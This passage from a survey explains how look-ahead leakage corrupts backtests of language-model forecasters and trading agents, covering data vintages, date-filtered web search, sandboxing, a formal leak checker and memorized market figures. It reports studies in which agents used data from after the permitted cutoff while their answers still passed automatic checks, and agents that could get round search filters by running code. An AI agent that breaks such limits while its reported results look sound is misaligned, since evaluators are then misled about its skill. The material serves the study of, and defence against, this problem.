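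MACROCAST, a small forecasting model trained on numbers rather than text, uses a third collection, called FRED-MD. It contains monthly American series, and its vintages go back to August 1999. The first vintage contained 112 series, and the December 2024 vintage contained 126. Carriero and colleagues include each series in the test only from the vintage in which it first appears.

They admit one departure from this rule. They took the list of series to exclude and the formulas that make each series stable from work on the full revised data. Neither choice gives the model a future value, but a forecaster in 1999 could not have made either choice in the same way.

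### The uneven end of the data

Some statistics appear sooner than others. The unemployment rate usually comes out on the first Friday after the month it describes, while the first estimate of GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends. On 29 July 2020, an investor therefore had unemployment for June but GDP only up to March. Forecasters call this uneven end of a data set the ragged edge.

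An assumed delay is a poor substitute for the actual release date, as it is with company results. In late 2025 a federal government shutdown held up much of the data behind GDP, and BEA did not publish its first estimate for the third quarter until 23 December. An evaluator who assumed the usual one-month delay would have given the model that figure almost eight weeks early.

Most statistical models need complete data, so researchers fill in missing values. Carriero and colleagues make each forecast from data up to the previous month. If a series ends one month earlier than that, they repeat its last value, and they drop series with longer delays. Arunkumar and colleagues forecast each missing value from the two preceding monthly changes. Both methods use only data that was public when the forecast was made.

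A filled value can be badly wrong when the economy changes suddenly. On 29 July 2020, repeating the latest growth rate would have given −5.0% for a quarter that BEA was about to report at −32.9%. A language model does not need a complete table, so the evaluator can leave the gap and say which period each figure describes. If the test uses filled values, the prompt should label them as estimates.

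### Which vintage to score against

If the model is trading shares, the score comes from prices, and revisions to GDP do not affect it. But some tests ask the model to forecast the statistic itself. The evaluator then has to decide which vintage counts as the right answer, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose one model had forecast −33% for the second quarter of 2020 and another −29%:

| Scored against | Published value | Error of the −33% forecast | Error of the −29% forecast |
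|---|---|---|---|
| First release | −32.9% | 0.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Vintage six months after the quarter | −31.4% | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Current vintage | −28.0% | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |

The first model wins by a wide margin against the first release, narrowly after six months, and loses clearly against the current figure.

Arunkumar and colleagues score forecasts against the first release. This suits a test about markets, because investors react to the number on the day it comes out. But the first release contains errors that later data correct, so a forecaster who judged the economy well may get a poor score. Carriero and colleagues use the vintage from about six months after the date being forecast, to avoid the noise of the earliest figures without penalizing the forecaster for revisions made years later. The current vintage is probably closest to what happened in the economy,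 but it also includes changes in method that nobody could have forecast, and the scores may change with the next annual update.

None of these choices causes leakage by itself, but an evaluator could try several and report the one that makes the model look best. The evaluator should therefore choose one before running the test.

### What a model already remembers of these figures

Using the correct vintage controls only the data given to the model. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) examined what a language model recalls of the same statistics from its training. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model with a stated cutoff of April 2024, with no data or web access. The researchers asked for quarterly values going back to the 1940s, repeated each question ten times and averaged the answers.

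The model recalled some series much more accurately than others. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for industrial production growth. Its GDP figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. A later section covers its memory of share prices and other market data.

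Crane and colleagues then asked for two versions of GDP growth, the first release and the fully revised figure. They worked out which mixture of the two published series best matched the answers for 1980 to 2019. When they had asked for the first release, the best match was:

answer ≈ 0.66 × first release + 0.34 × revised figure

For a quarter first published at 2% and later revised to 4%, this formula gives about 2.7%, a number that may never have appeared in any vintage. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, the weights were 0.59 on that figure and 0.41 on the first release. The formula describes a tendency, and the averaged answers typically differed from it by about 1.5 percentage points. Crane and colleagues attribute the mixing to training text, much of which discusses GDP without making clear which vintage it means.

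Their next test checked whether data from later quarters influenced the model's answers. They asked for the first release again but told the model not to use data from any later period. They then calculated the surprise in the following quarter, which is the difference between that quarter's actual growth and the average forecast in a survey of professional forecasters. Nobody could have known this surprise in advance, so if the model followed the instruction, its errors should be unrelated to it.

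In the simplest comparison, Crane and colleagues found no relation between the model's answer for one quarter's growth and growth in the next quarter. They found one after controlling for growth in the current and two preceding quarters and for the growth that forecasters expected next. A surprise of one percentage point in the next quarter then went with an answer 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989. Over the whole period, including 2020, the relation disappeared. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so much on the controls and the years.

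The evidence on release dates is easier to interpret. Crane and colleagues told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. on a given day and asked for the latest month for which a statistic was available. They asked this question ten times for each of 13 well-known monthly statistics, for every day of a 60-week period starting on 1 January 2014. They counted a day as a failure for a statistic if more than half the answers named a month whose figure had not yet been released.

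The model failed on each of the 13 statistics on no more than 7% of days, but the failures fell on different days, so it failed on at least one statistic on 20.2% of days. Most failures came just before a release. In early January 2015, for instance, the model answered that the December unemployment rate was already out. In a normal year it would have been, but that month the report came out unusually late, on the 9th.

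The opposite mistake, naming an old figure when a newer one was available, was even more common. Crane and colleagues tried to correct it by telling the model to name the newer figure whenever it was at least 51% sure. This made the answers on construction spending more accurate, but for consumer prices it led to more premature answers and lower accuracy overall.

An evaluator can include the dates in the snapshot, which largely avoids relying on the model's memory of the calendar. For 29 July 2020, the prompt could state that the latest GDP figure covers the first quarter and that BEA will publish the next one at 8:30 the following morning. BEA announces its release dates in advance, so the prompt would reveal only information that was public at the time.

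Values that a model learned in training are harder to control. Suppose a snapshot for 31 July 2020 correctly gives second-quarter growth as −32.9%. A recent model's training data probably also included the later revision to −31.4% and the record growth in the next quarter. The model may therefore treat the figure in the prompt as too pessimistic and buy shares, which would look like good judgement.

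Crane and colleagues put no data in their prompts, so their results do not show how often a model uses a remembered figure instead of a supplied one. They suggest that supplying recent values may help, but they did not test this. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for figures that are not in the snapshot. If −31.4% appears in a decision dated 31 July, it almost certainly came from training. Finding no such figure is only weak evidence against leakage, because a model can act on a remembered recovery without quoting a number.

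## How can an agent that searches the web and runs code be kept before the decision date?

In the tests described so far, the evaluator chose every item in the snapshot and could check each one before the model received it. An agent with tools gathers some of its material itself by searching the web, calling data services, and writing and running code, so nobody knows in advance what it will read. If the decision date is 29 July 2020 and the agent searches the web in 2026, the evaluator needs a way to keep out six years of later text and data.

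### Search results with a date limit

The usual method is to limit searches by date. For instance, adding `before:2020-07-29` to a Google search returns only pages that Google dates before that day.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, collected cases in which date limits on web searches failed. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only results from January to September 2024. One result had a stated publication date of 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize. They blame some of these failures on later edits and sidebars, which also add later information to stored news pages. In other cases, the search engine has no reliable record of when a page first appeared.

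These examples were hand-picked, so they could not show how common the problem is. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches limited to dates before the question opened and downloaded about 100 pages. A language model then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (gives the answer).

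| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated the answer or gave it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The percentages are approximate because the grader made mistakes. It gave the same grade as people on 76% of the 134 pages that both graded, and most disagreements were only one grade apart.

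Leakage was more common for older dates. On Google, about 46% of the pages retrieved for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. El Lahib and colleagues suggest this is because older pages have had more time to collect updates. A backtest set in 2020 would probably have at least as much leakage as one set in 2021.

Checking the date printed on a page is not enough to keep out later information. El Lahib and colleagues retrieved a page that was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. They also retrieved a 2016 article whose main text contained no later information, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

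A page can also reveal an outcome by leaving something out. For a question from 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of conflict between them that ran to 2025 and listed no war. Similarly, a model deciding in 2020 could infer that a company survived if it read a company history that ran to 2025 and mentioned no bankruptcy.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the later information helped. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the forecasting model's training data ended, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that strongly indicated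 or gave the answer.

The experiment probably overstates how large the effect would be in an ordinary test. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model received the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that a real search would also return. Still, the clean pages barely improved the forecasts, so an evaluator who sees a large gain from date-limited search on questions like these should suspect leakage.

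### Rankings shaped by later events

Later events can affect a search even if every page it returns was written before the decision date, because the search engine ranks those pages using current software and current information about what turned out to matter.

When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with the date unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They present these as only likely cases of leakage because they could not compare the results with what the same searches would have returned at the time.

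Such a ranking could be as useful to an investor as a forecast. An agent researching an airline as of 2019 might find an old article on pandemic risk near the top of its results, although few people had read it by then. A filter that checks pages one at a time would not remove the article, because its text and date are correct.

Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by a simple count of the query's words, giving more weight to words that are rare on other pages. Another option is to rank them with an older language model. Either method could return much less useful pages, leaving the agent with a worse search engine than investors had on the decision date.

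### Data services, notes and code

Most data services return the current version of a figure. In 2002, the energy company Enron drastically changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues cite research showing that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. An agent using such a database to decide whether to buy Enron shares in 2000 would therefore get earnings that nobody had seen that year. If a service keeps earlier versions, as the St. Louis Fed does, the evaluator should build the decision date into the tool so that the agent cannot omit or change it.

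An agent's instructions, like its notes, can carry later outcomes into a test of an earlier date. Ang and colleagues describe a "meta agent" that runs after each portfolio rebalancing. It compares the other agents' forecasts with actual returns over the past three years, looks for repeated errors, and rewrites the agents' prompts and code. This is ordinary learning in live use, but if an evaluator let the system improve itself until 2026 and then tested it on 2024, the new prompts and code would already reflect 2024 returns.

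Such a lesson may look like a general trading rule, with nothing to show that it came from a known outcome. For example, *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own methods, includes a stored note that recommends a small sale when a share's price is above both its estimated value and a trading signal. The agent wrote the note after a sale of this kind had earned a small profit.

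*CLQT* (2026), a test of portfolio-managing agents, passes all data, including the agent's stored notes, through a single gate that compares each item's timestamp with the decision time. A note's timestamp has to be when the outcome became known, because the trade date would be too early. Rewritten prompts and code also need dated versions, so that the evaluator can load the ones that existed on the decision date.

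An agent that runs code can also get around a filter on its search tool. It could use Python to download a page directly or to open a price file that an earlier test left on the computer. *FutureSim* (2026), which has agents forecast events as a simulated calendar moves forward, therefore runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. The agent can open folders of news articles only up to the simulated date and cannot see the files of other runs. Its only outside connection is to the company that runs the language model. The evaluator must also turn off any web search that this company offers with its model, because the search would run on the company's computers and its results would reach the agent through the permitted connection.

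*TimeSage-EV* (2026) uses similar restrictions for agents that analyse data series. It blocks the parts of Python that connect to a network and leaves the agent one search tool, which returns only pages archived before the cutoff.

### Pages saved in advance

The most direct way to guard against pages changing later is to save them at the time. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, does this while the answer to a question is still unknown. According to its *Backtesting with LLMs*, the company's research agents typically collect 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question, mostly news but also company filings, data sets and analysts' reports. The company stores the pages' text in a database, which later agents search as if it were the web, with no internet connection.

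Its first collection covered about 150 questions and 1.5 million web addresses, and the second covers 1,500 questions and about 15 million addresses. The agent cannot see edits made after the collection date, and every model tested on a question can use the same material.

The main drawback is that somebody has to save the pages before the outcome is known. An evaluator who decides in 2026 to test a decision from July 2020 has to rely on what public archives happened to save, which may not include many of the articles an investor could have read. Even a collection made on time contains only what the research agents looked for, so if a later agent runs a better search, the relevant page may be missing.

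Search rankings can also reveal later information, even when the text of the pages is saved. El Lahib and colleagues report that an earlier FutureSearch system ranked pages with a live Google search and then removed every result that was not in the saved collection. Its developers acknowledged that the order of the remaining results could reflect what is relevant today.

### Filtering a live search

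*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent search the live web but filters the results in two steps, together called temporal masking. When the agent writes a query, the evaluator's software adds a date limit that the agent cannot change. A separate language model then removes any result that contains information from after the cutoff. This model receives each result's title, address, publication time and text extract, along with the cutoff date. It does not receive the question or its answer, because a filter given the answer might also remove legitimate evidence from before the cutoff that points to it.

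The main test used 300 questions whose answers became known between March and September 2026. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues had four models answer the same questions under three conditions. GLM-5, a Chinese model, scored 45.45 out of 100 without search, 56.10 with search and both steps, and 72.45 with search and only the date limit. Dropping the second step raised all four models' scores, by 12.65 to 16.35 points. The best and worst of the 27 model setups in the main test were only 11.0 points apart, so search rules can affect a score more than the choice of model.

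Not all of the extra points came from leakage. The second step kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and some of the removed results mixed later facts with legitimate background. It also removed speculation about the future and schedules of upcoming events. In a financial test, this could remove the date of Apple's next earnings report, which the snapshot should include.

Paleka and colleagues point out a less obvious problem with such filters. Suppose an article confidently predicted the wrong outcome, and its publisher later added a correction. The filter removes the article because of the correction, so the agent never reads a prediction that might have misled it at the time, which makes the test easier than the real decision was.

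Ma and colleagues also checked the filtered results from the main test for leaks. Another language model found facts from after the decision date in 137 of 10,000 results, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had judged clean.

The rate per decision is higher, because an agent reads several results. In this test it could retrieve up to 20. If the filter kept eight of them and leaks were spread at random, the chance of at least one leak would be:

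1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁸ ≈ 10%

A search cutoff can also fail if the question has the wrong date. Ma and colleagues allowed searches up to the day before each question's recorded resolution date. For a question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was dated on that last permitted day, so a search within the cutoff could still find the result.

### Closed stores of dated data

An evaluator can also replace the web with a database in which every item has an availability time. *OpenPM* (2026), another test of portfolio-managing agents, uses such a database, with about 1.46 million news articles and 210,801 extracts from the filings of 506 companies. The software shows the agent a field only after its availability time has passed.

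Closing the data store does not keep an agent before the decision date if the store contains data from many dates and the agent chooses among them. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agent setups a fixed copy of a commercial financial database and asked them to write the queries for investment research tasks. Experts audited 900 runs. The agent's result passed the automatic check in 380 runs, but in 193 of those the agent had broken a rule about which data it could use for the date in question. An agent can reach the right answer from a later version of a record if the figure never changed, so checking only the answer does not reveal the error.

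The table compares the methods.

| Method | Later edits to pages | Rankings shaped by later events | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live search with a date limit | Often get through | Remain | Little preparation, but unreliable results |
| Date limit plus content filter | Mostly removed | Remain | Loss of legitimate pages |
| Pages saved before the outcome | Kept out | Depend on the search tool | Someone must save the pages in time |
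| Closed store that releases data by availability time | Kept out if the text and times are correct | Depend on the search tool | The agent can use only what the evaluator collected |

The closed store is usually the best choice for a backtest that covers many years, because dated archives of prices, filings and economic statistics already exist. News is harder to reconstruct. Filtered live search can fill some gaps, but the evaluator should report results with and without it.

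### A definition of freedom from look-ahead

All these methods try to achieve the same property, which *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) defines exactly. The definition comes from computer security, where a program satisfies non-interference if changing its secret inputs never changes its public output. Fonseca treats the future as the secret input and the decision as the public output, so an agent has the property if changing what happens after the decision date never changes its decision.

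Call the whole chain of steps from data to decision a pipeline. Take two sets of data, *D* and *D*′, that are identical in everything available by time *t* but may differ in anything that became available later. The pipeline is free of look-ahead if, for every time *t* and every such pair:

decision at *t* from *D* = decision at *t* from *D*′

In other words, changing later data never changes an earlier decision.

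Suppose a rule buys a share on Tuesday evening if Tuesday's price is below the week's average. The table shows two versions of the week that differ only on Friday.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 104 |
| *D*′ | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 88 | 100 |

With *D*, the rule buys on Tuesday because 102 is below 104. With *D*′, it doesn't buy, because 102 is above 100. Friday's price changed Tuesday's decision, so the rule uses future data. A rule that compared Tuesday's price with the average of Monday and Tuesday would make the same decision whatever Friday's price was.

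An evaluator can use this definition to test for a leak by changing the later data and running the pipeline again. If the decision changes, and randomness in the model didn't cause the change, there is a leak. But the decision can also stay the same despite a leak. If the second version had put Friday's price at 107, for example, the average would have been 103.8 and the rule would still have bought.

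Whether a test finds a leak also depends on which days it checks. Wang planted 48 leaks in a trading benchmark and found all of them by checking the days on which the agent made decisions. In the 2026 runs, a check on fixed days missed every leak that reached only one day ahead.

### What a program can prove

Fonseca proves that no program can correctly determine, for every pipeline, whether it is free of look-ahead if the time at which an item becomes available may depend on the values of other data. In that case, the problem is undecidable.

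The proof uses a pipeline that runs another computer program, one step per day. On the day that program stops, the pipeline labels the next day's price as already available and uses it in the decision. It uses no future price on any other day, so it leaks only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no method can determine, for every pipeline of this kind, whether it leaks.

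A tester who keeps trying dates and changes will eventually find a leak if one exists, but no amount of this testing can prove that there is none. It may still be possible to prove by other means that a particular pipeline has no leaks.

Real data rarely behave like the pipeline in the proof. A statistical agency, for example, sets the time of a release in advance, regardless of the number it will publish. Fonseca therefore restricts pipelines to availability times that come from schedules, fixed delays and the recorded times of other items. Under this restriction, a program can check a pipeline in one pass, in time roughly proportional to its length.

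The checker records each calculated result as available only from the time its latest input became available. Suppose a pipeline divides Apple's profit for the June 2020 quarter, published on 30 July, by a share price from 29 July. The result counts as available on 30 July, and the checker rejects any decision on the 29th that uses it. Saving the result in a file labelled "29 July" makes no difference, because the checker keeps the 30 July availability time. A decision on the 29th can use an economic series as it stood that day, even though the archive also contains later versions.

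The checker is cautious and rejects some harmless formulas because it does not examine what a calculation does with a value. For example, it would reject a formula that subtracts tomorrow's price from itself, although the result is always zero and reveals nothing about that price.

Fonseca tested the checker on 53 pipelines, 33 with leaks and 20 without. It caught every leak but rejected 15 of the 20 clean pipelines. A test that changed later data and reran each pipeline missed 18 of the 33 leaks, and a method that compared results across shifted time windows missed all 33. Neither of these two methods rejected a clean pipeline. Fonseca designed the cases to be difficult, including leaks on days that the rerun test did not sample, so these results are not estimates of how often any of the three would fail in practice.

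The proof covers only how the pipeline handles dates, so it also depends on the timestamps being correct. If the page that mentioned Finland joining NATO enters the pipeline with its stated date of 2020, the checker will accept it. The proof does not cover memory leakage either, because the model's training data do not appear in the pipeline's code.

An agent that writes its own code can read a figure and use it to choose which date to request next. Availability then depends on a data value, so the pipeline no longer meets Fonseca's restriction. The evaluator can avoid this by setting the date inside the tool, as Ma and colleagues do.

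### Agents that build their own backtest

In the tests above, the evaluator tried to keep later data away from the agent. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead left the web open and measured whether agents kept to the cutoff themselves. A language model plays an investor who has a trading strategy in mind and explains the details only when asked. The investor also states, in everyday words, the latest date the agent's data may come from. The agent must find the data, build a backtest and deliver the results.

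Cao and colleagues ran four coding agents on ten tasks, three times each, for a total of 120 sessions. Each agent could search the web and use a service with 247 financial data functions. For comparison, they also ran Claude Opus 5.5 without tools in another 30 sessions.

Programs then checked the files the agents delivered. The data-cutoff check failed if any row was dated after the cutoff. The fill-order check required each trade to take place on a later date than the signal that caused it. It also required that any company accounts used to open a position had been announced by that date.

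| Agent | Sessions | Passed the data-cutoff check | Passed the fill-order check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 30 | 11 | 21 |
| Codex | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini CLI | 30 | 11 | 9 |
| Kimi Code | 30 | 9 | 10 |
| All four agents | 120 | 55 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without tools | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Sixty-five agent sessions failed the data-cutoff check and 57 failed the fill-order check. An agent that delivers nothing to check scores zero and also fails, so these counts don't measure how many agents used future information. The model without tools, for example, failed both checks in every session, although it had no way to download any data.

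Cao and colleagues do not report how many of the 120 sessions failed because of late data and how many because of missing files, so the totals of 65 and 57 are upper limits on real violations. Missing files were probably common, because each session allowed at most six turns of five minutes and 70% of the agents' turns ran out of time. In 77 sessions, the simulated investor gave up before getting a satisfactory result.

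The investor was satisfied in 35 sessions. In 29 of them, the agent delivered no trade log or no prices, so nobody could reconstruct the returns it reported. Fifteen of the 35 failed at least one of the two date checks, which Cao and colleagues attribute to data from after the cutoff or trades filled before their signals. But missing files also score zero on these checks, so some of the 15 may have failed for that reason. The published results therefore support only the claim that agents used later data or mistimed trades in up to 15 of the 35 sessions, or 43%.

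None of the 150 sessions met the full acceptance standard, which required a satisfied investor and no failure on any of 15 checks. This result is not good evidence about look-ahead either, because all 120 agent sessions failed one strict check on the completeness of the delivered work, and 119 failed another. Each check alone would have brought acceptance to almost zero.

Even without those two checks, only two sessions would have been admitted, because the agents made many other errors. They delivered the strategy the investor wanted in just 25 of the 120 sessions, and the delivered trades never fully reproduced the reported returns.

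An agent can meet the standard. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues let a version of Claude Code keep notes between sessions and gave it feedback after each attempt. It passed all 15 checks on all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task.

Data can pass the data-cutoff check and still contain later information, because the check covers only the date of each row. A file downloaded in 2026 could contain Apple's split-adjusted price or a revised growth figure under a 2020 date. To detect such values, the evaluator would have to compare the agent's file with an archive of the figures as first published.

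## What do language models remember of market history, and why does it matter?

A closed data store with correct timestamps controls what a model reads during a test, but the model can still use what it learned in training. For large American markets, that includes many exact prices and economic figures.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, mainly tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. For every trading day from January 1990 to February 2025, they gave the model the date and asked for the closing value of the S&P 500, supplying no other data. The last 17 months of this period came after the cutoff. For those months they told the model that its training data ran to the end of 2025, presumably so that it would attempt an answer. It still gave no answer for 62 of the 354 trading days.

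They asked similar questions about share prices and economic statistics. In another test, they gave the model about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal* and asked it for the date.

| Question | Measure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 close | Average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500, change from the previous day | Correct direction | 80.6% | 45.7% |
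| Unemployment rate | Average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | Average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth, first estimate | Average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Headlines | Correct year | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Headlines | Correct day | 47.0% | 7.9% |

The errors in the index level exaggerate the contrast between the model's performance before and after the cutoff. The market rose after the cutoff, so a model that repeated the last level it knew would fall further behind each month. The direction of the daily change is a fairer measure. The model predicted it correctly four times in five before the cutoff and slightly less than half the time afterward.

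Direction is also the better measure when the prompt contains recent prices. With the two previous closes in the prompt, the average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and only 0.64% after it, because repeating yesterday's price gets about that close. The model got the direction right on 80.8% of days before the cutoff and 54.4% after it.

In a variant of the headline test, the model also had to give the index's close on the next trading day. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report average errors of 0.01% before the cutoff and 0.22% after it. These are probably fractions, meaning 1% and 22%, because the model misdated the later headlines by more than a year on average and could hardly have placed the index within 0.22%. Even a 1% error would mean that the model could tell from undated news roughly where the market stood the next day.

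### Famous companies and recent years

GPT-4o recalled the share prices of large companies much more accurately than those of small ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted shares into five groups by company size and asked the model for month-end prices. For 2014 to 2023, the average error was 3.2% in the group of largest companies and 15.2% in the smallest. The model got the direction of the monthly change right 79.5% of the time for the largest companies and 48.6% for the smallest.

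Recall was also more accurate for recent years than for distant ones. In one run of the index test, the model correctly stated whether the S&P 500 rose or fell on 59% of days in the 1990s and 98% of days from 2016 to 2023. Its average error in the later period was 0.03%, or about one point when the index is at 4,000.

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern using more than 197,000 questions about the finances of American companies. Models knew more about larger companies and recent years, but were also more likely to invent figures for those companies and years. A model's decision may therefore draw on false memories as well as true ones.

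Among seven large technology companies, GPT-4o's average error ranged from 0.4% for Meta to 36% for Apple. Share splits may explain part of the difference, since Apple split its shares several times during the test period and Meta did not. Most of the error for Apple came from answers that were too low, which is what we would expect if the model had learned split-adjusted prices. Giving the model the previous two months' prices, which show the scale, cut the error for Apple to 5.9%.

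When the prompt included two earlier prices, the model named the right direction for 72% to 76% of the sampled shares after the cutoff, about the same as before it, so memory does not seem to explain the result. Nobody forecasts monthly share prices that well, so the way the study calculates direction may be inflating the figure.

Language models recall market history best for the companies and periods that evaluators often choose. Benhenda's test, for example, used five large technology companies in 2021. A backtest on small companies in the 1990s would probably be less distorted by recall, though less is known about how the training text covered such companies.

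### Other and newer models

Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found weaker recall. The model's average error for the S&P 500 was 2.0% before its stated cutoff of December 2023 and 14.7% after.

Some newer models remember more than older ones. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same multiple-choice questions on American financial facts tied to specific dates. GPT-4o scored 50% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 76%, while guessing would score about 27%.

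*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests 2026 models on 9,000 questions about Chinese and American financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. The models Sol and Luna recalled company earnings significantly less well for periods after each model's measured knowledge boundary. This is consistent with Wang's earlier result that GPT-5.6 Luna predicted price reactions more accurately for events before its cutoff.

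*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) covers models from more developers. It tests Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,300 settled prediction markets, including some on companies, commodities and the economy. The markets are yes-or-no questions, so its scores can't be compared with GPT-4o's errors in daily closing prices.

### Memory in embeddings

Some researchers use a language model only to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and then forecast with an ordinary statistical model fitted to those numbers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues examined whether the language model's memory can leak into these forecasts too.

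Researchers made embeddings of unfinished sentences that named a statistic and a date but stopped before the value. They fitted a regression to the latest five years of embeddings and values, and used it to predict the next value. For inflation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual figures, compared with 0.33 for a five-year average. For unemployment, the corresponding correlations were 0.93 and 0.39. For GDP growth, the embeddings had no predictive power.

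The result that Lopez-Lira and colleagues interpret as memory may have a simpler explanation. Inflation and unemployment change slowly, so if neighbouring dates have similar embeddings, the regression can do well by carrying recent values forward. Consistent with this, embeddings of the date alone did almost as well as those that also named the statistic, and there was no effect for GDP growth, which fluctuates from quarter to quarter. Last month's value would have been a tougher benchmark than a five-year average.

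A second test used a program that reconstructs text from its embedding. In the most favourable setting, it recovered 73.6% of sentences that paired a date with the true S&P 500 value, compared with 50.0% of those with a random date. This gap disappeared when the program searched more widely. The evidence from embeddings is therefore much weaker than that from direct questions.

### A false cutoff and hidden names

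Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o behave as if its knowledge ended in 2010. They asked it for quarterly GDP growth and counted how often its answer was on the correct side of 2.5%. The system message, the standing instructions that come before a question, gave a false cutoff of December 2010. With that instruction, the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. After its real cutoff it was right for 40%, but that figure is based on six quarters at most.

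The system message in this test gave the false cutoff but no instruction to ignore anything. When the question also included an instruction to use only knowledge up to the end of 2010, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the other 13. The instruction changed the model's behaviour, but the model may still have known the figures it declined to give.

The other common precaution is masking. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors, and had a language model replace names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified one as a call from the first quarter of 2018 by Ethan Allen, an American furniture company. The masked text mentioned design centers, a retail division and a recent change in tax law, which probably helped.

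GPT-4o identified the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of masked calls by large companies overall, and in 31% of those by small ones. It gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but only 2% of Meta's, although it got the year right for 73% of Meta's calls. With the year right that often, guessing the quarter at random would have produced the right quarter and year about 18% of the time, so the study and the model probably numbered Meta's quarters differently.

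A model can recognise the company behind a text it has not memorised. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked headlines and grouped them by company and month, GPT-4o named 21% of the companies for headlines from before its cutoff and 29% for those from after it. Recognition becomes dangerous when the model also remembers what happened to the company's shares.

### Why a high score does not identify skill

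A model can remember a price without using it in a decision. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the two previous closes of the S&P 500 and asked it to "forecast" the next one. It got the direction right on 48.5% of days before its training cutoff and 51.8% after it, which shows no sign of memory. When they supplied the same two prices but asked what the close was, it got the direction right on 80.8% of days before the cutoff. The model had the information in both cases, but the wording of the prompt affected whether its answers reflected it.

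An evaluator who knows that a model remembers a period therefore still does not know how much of its score came from memory. Suppose a model calls the direction of 100 share prices and gets 80 right. Let *r* be the share of outcomes that it recalls correctly and uses, and *s* its accuracy on the rest, which it has to forecast. Then:

accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*

| Outcomes recalled (*r*) | Accuracy on the rest (*s*) | Total accuracy |
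|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |

A model's score on past outcomes depends on both recall and forecasting skill, so we can't measure skill from the score alone. On 100 past outcomes, a model that recalls none and forecasts with 80% accuracy would get about the same score as one that recalls 60 and guesses the other 40 by coin toss. On next year's prices, if they are equally predictable, the first would still be right about 80% of the time and the second about 50%.

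Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove a more general version for a single answer. They consider a hypothetical twin of the model, with the same design and training method, that learned only from information available by the decision date. The evaluator wants the twin's answer but can observe only the real model's. According to the proof, whatever instruction the real model is given, any answer it produces is compatible with any answer from the twin.

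The proof assumes that for every possible answer, some setting of the weights would produce it, which is easy to accept for a network with billions of weights. It assumes nothing about how an instruction changes the model's use of its weights, or about how the model resembles its twin. The proof depends mostly on this lack of assumptions, because if nothing connects the two models, we cannot learn anything about one from the other's answer.

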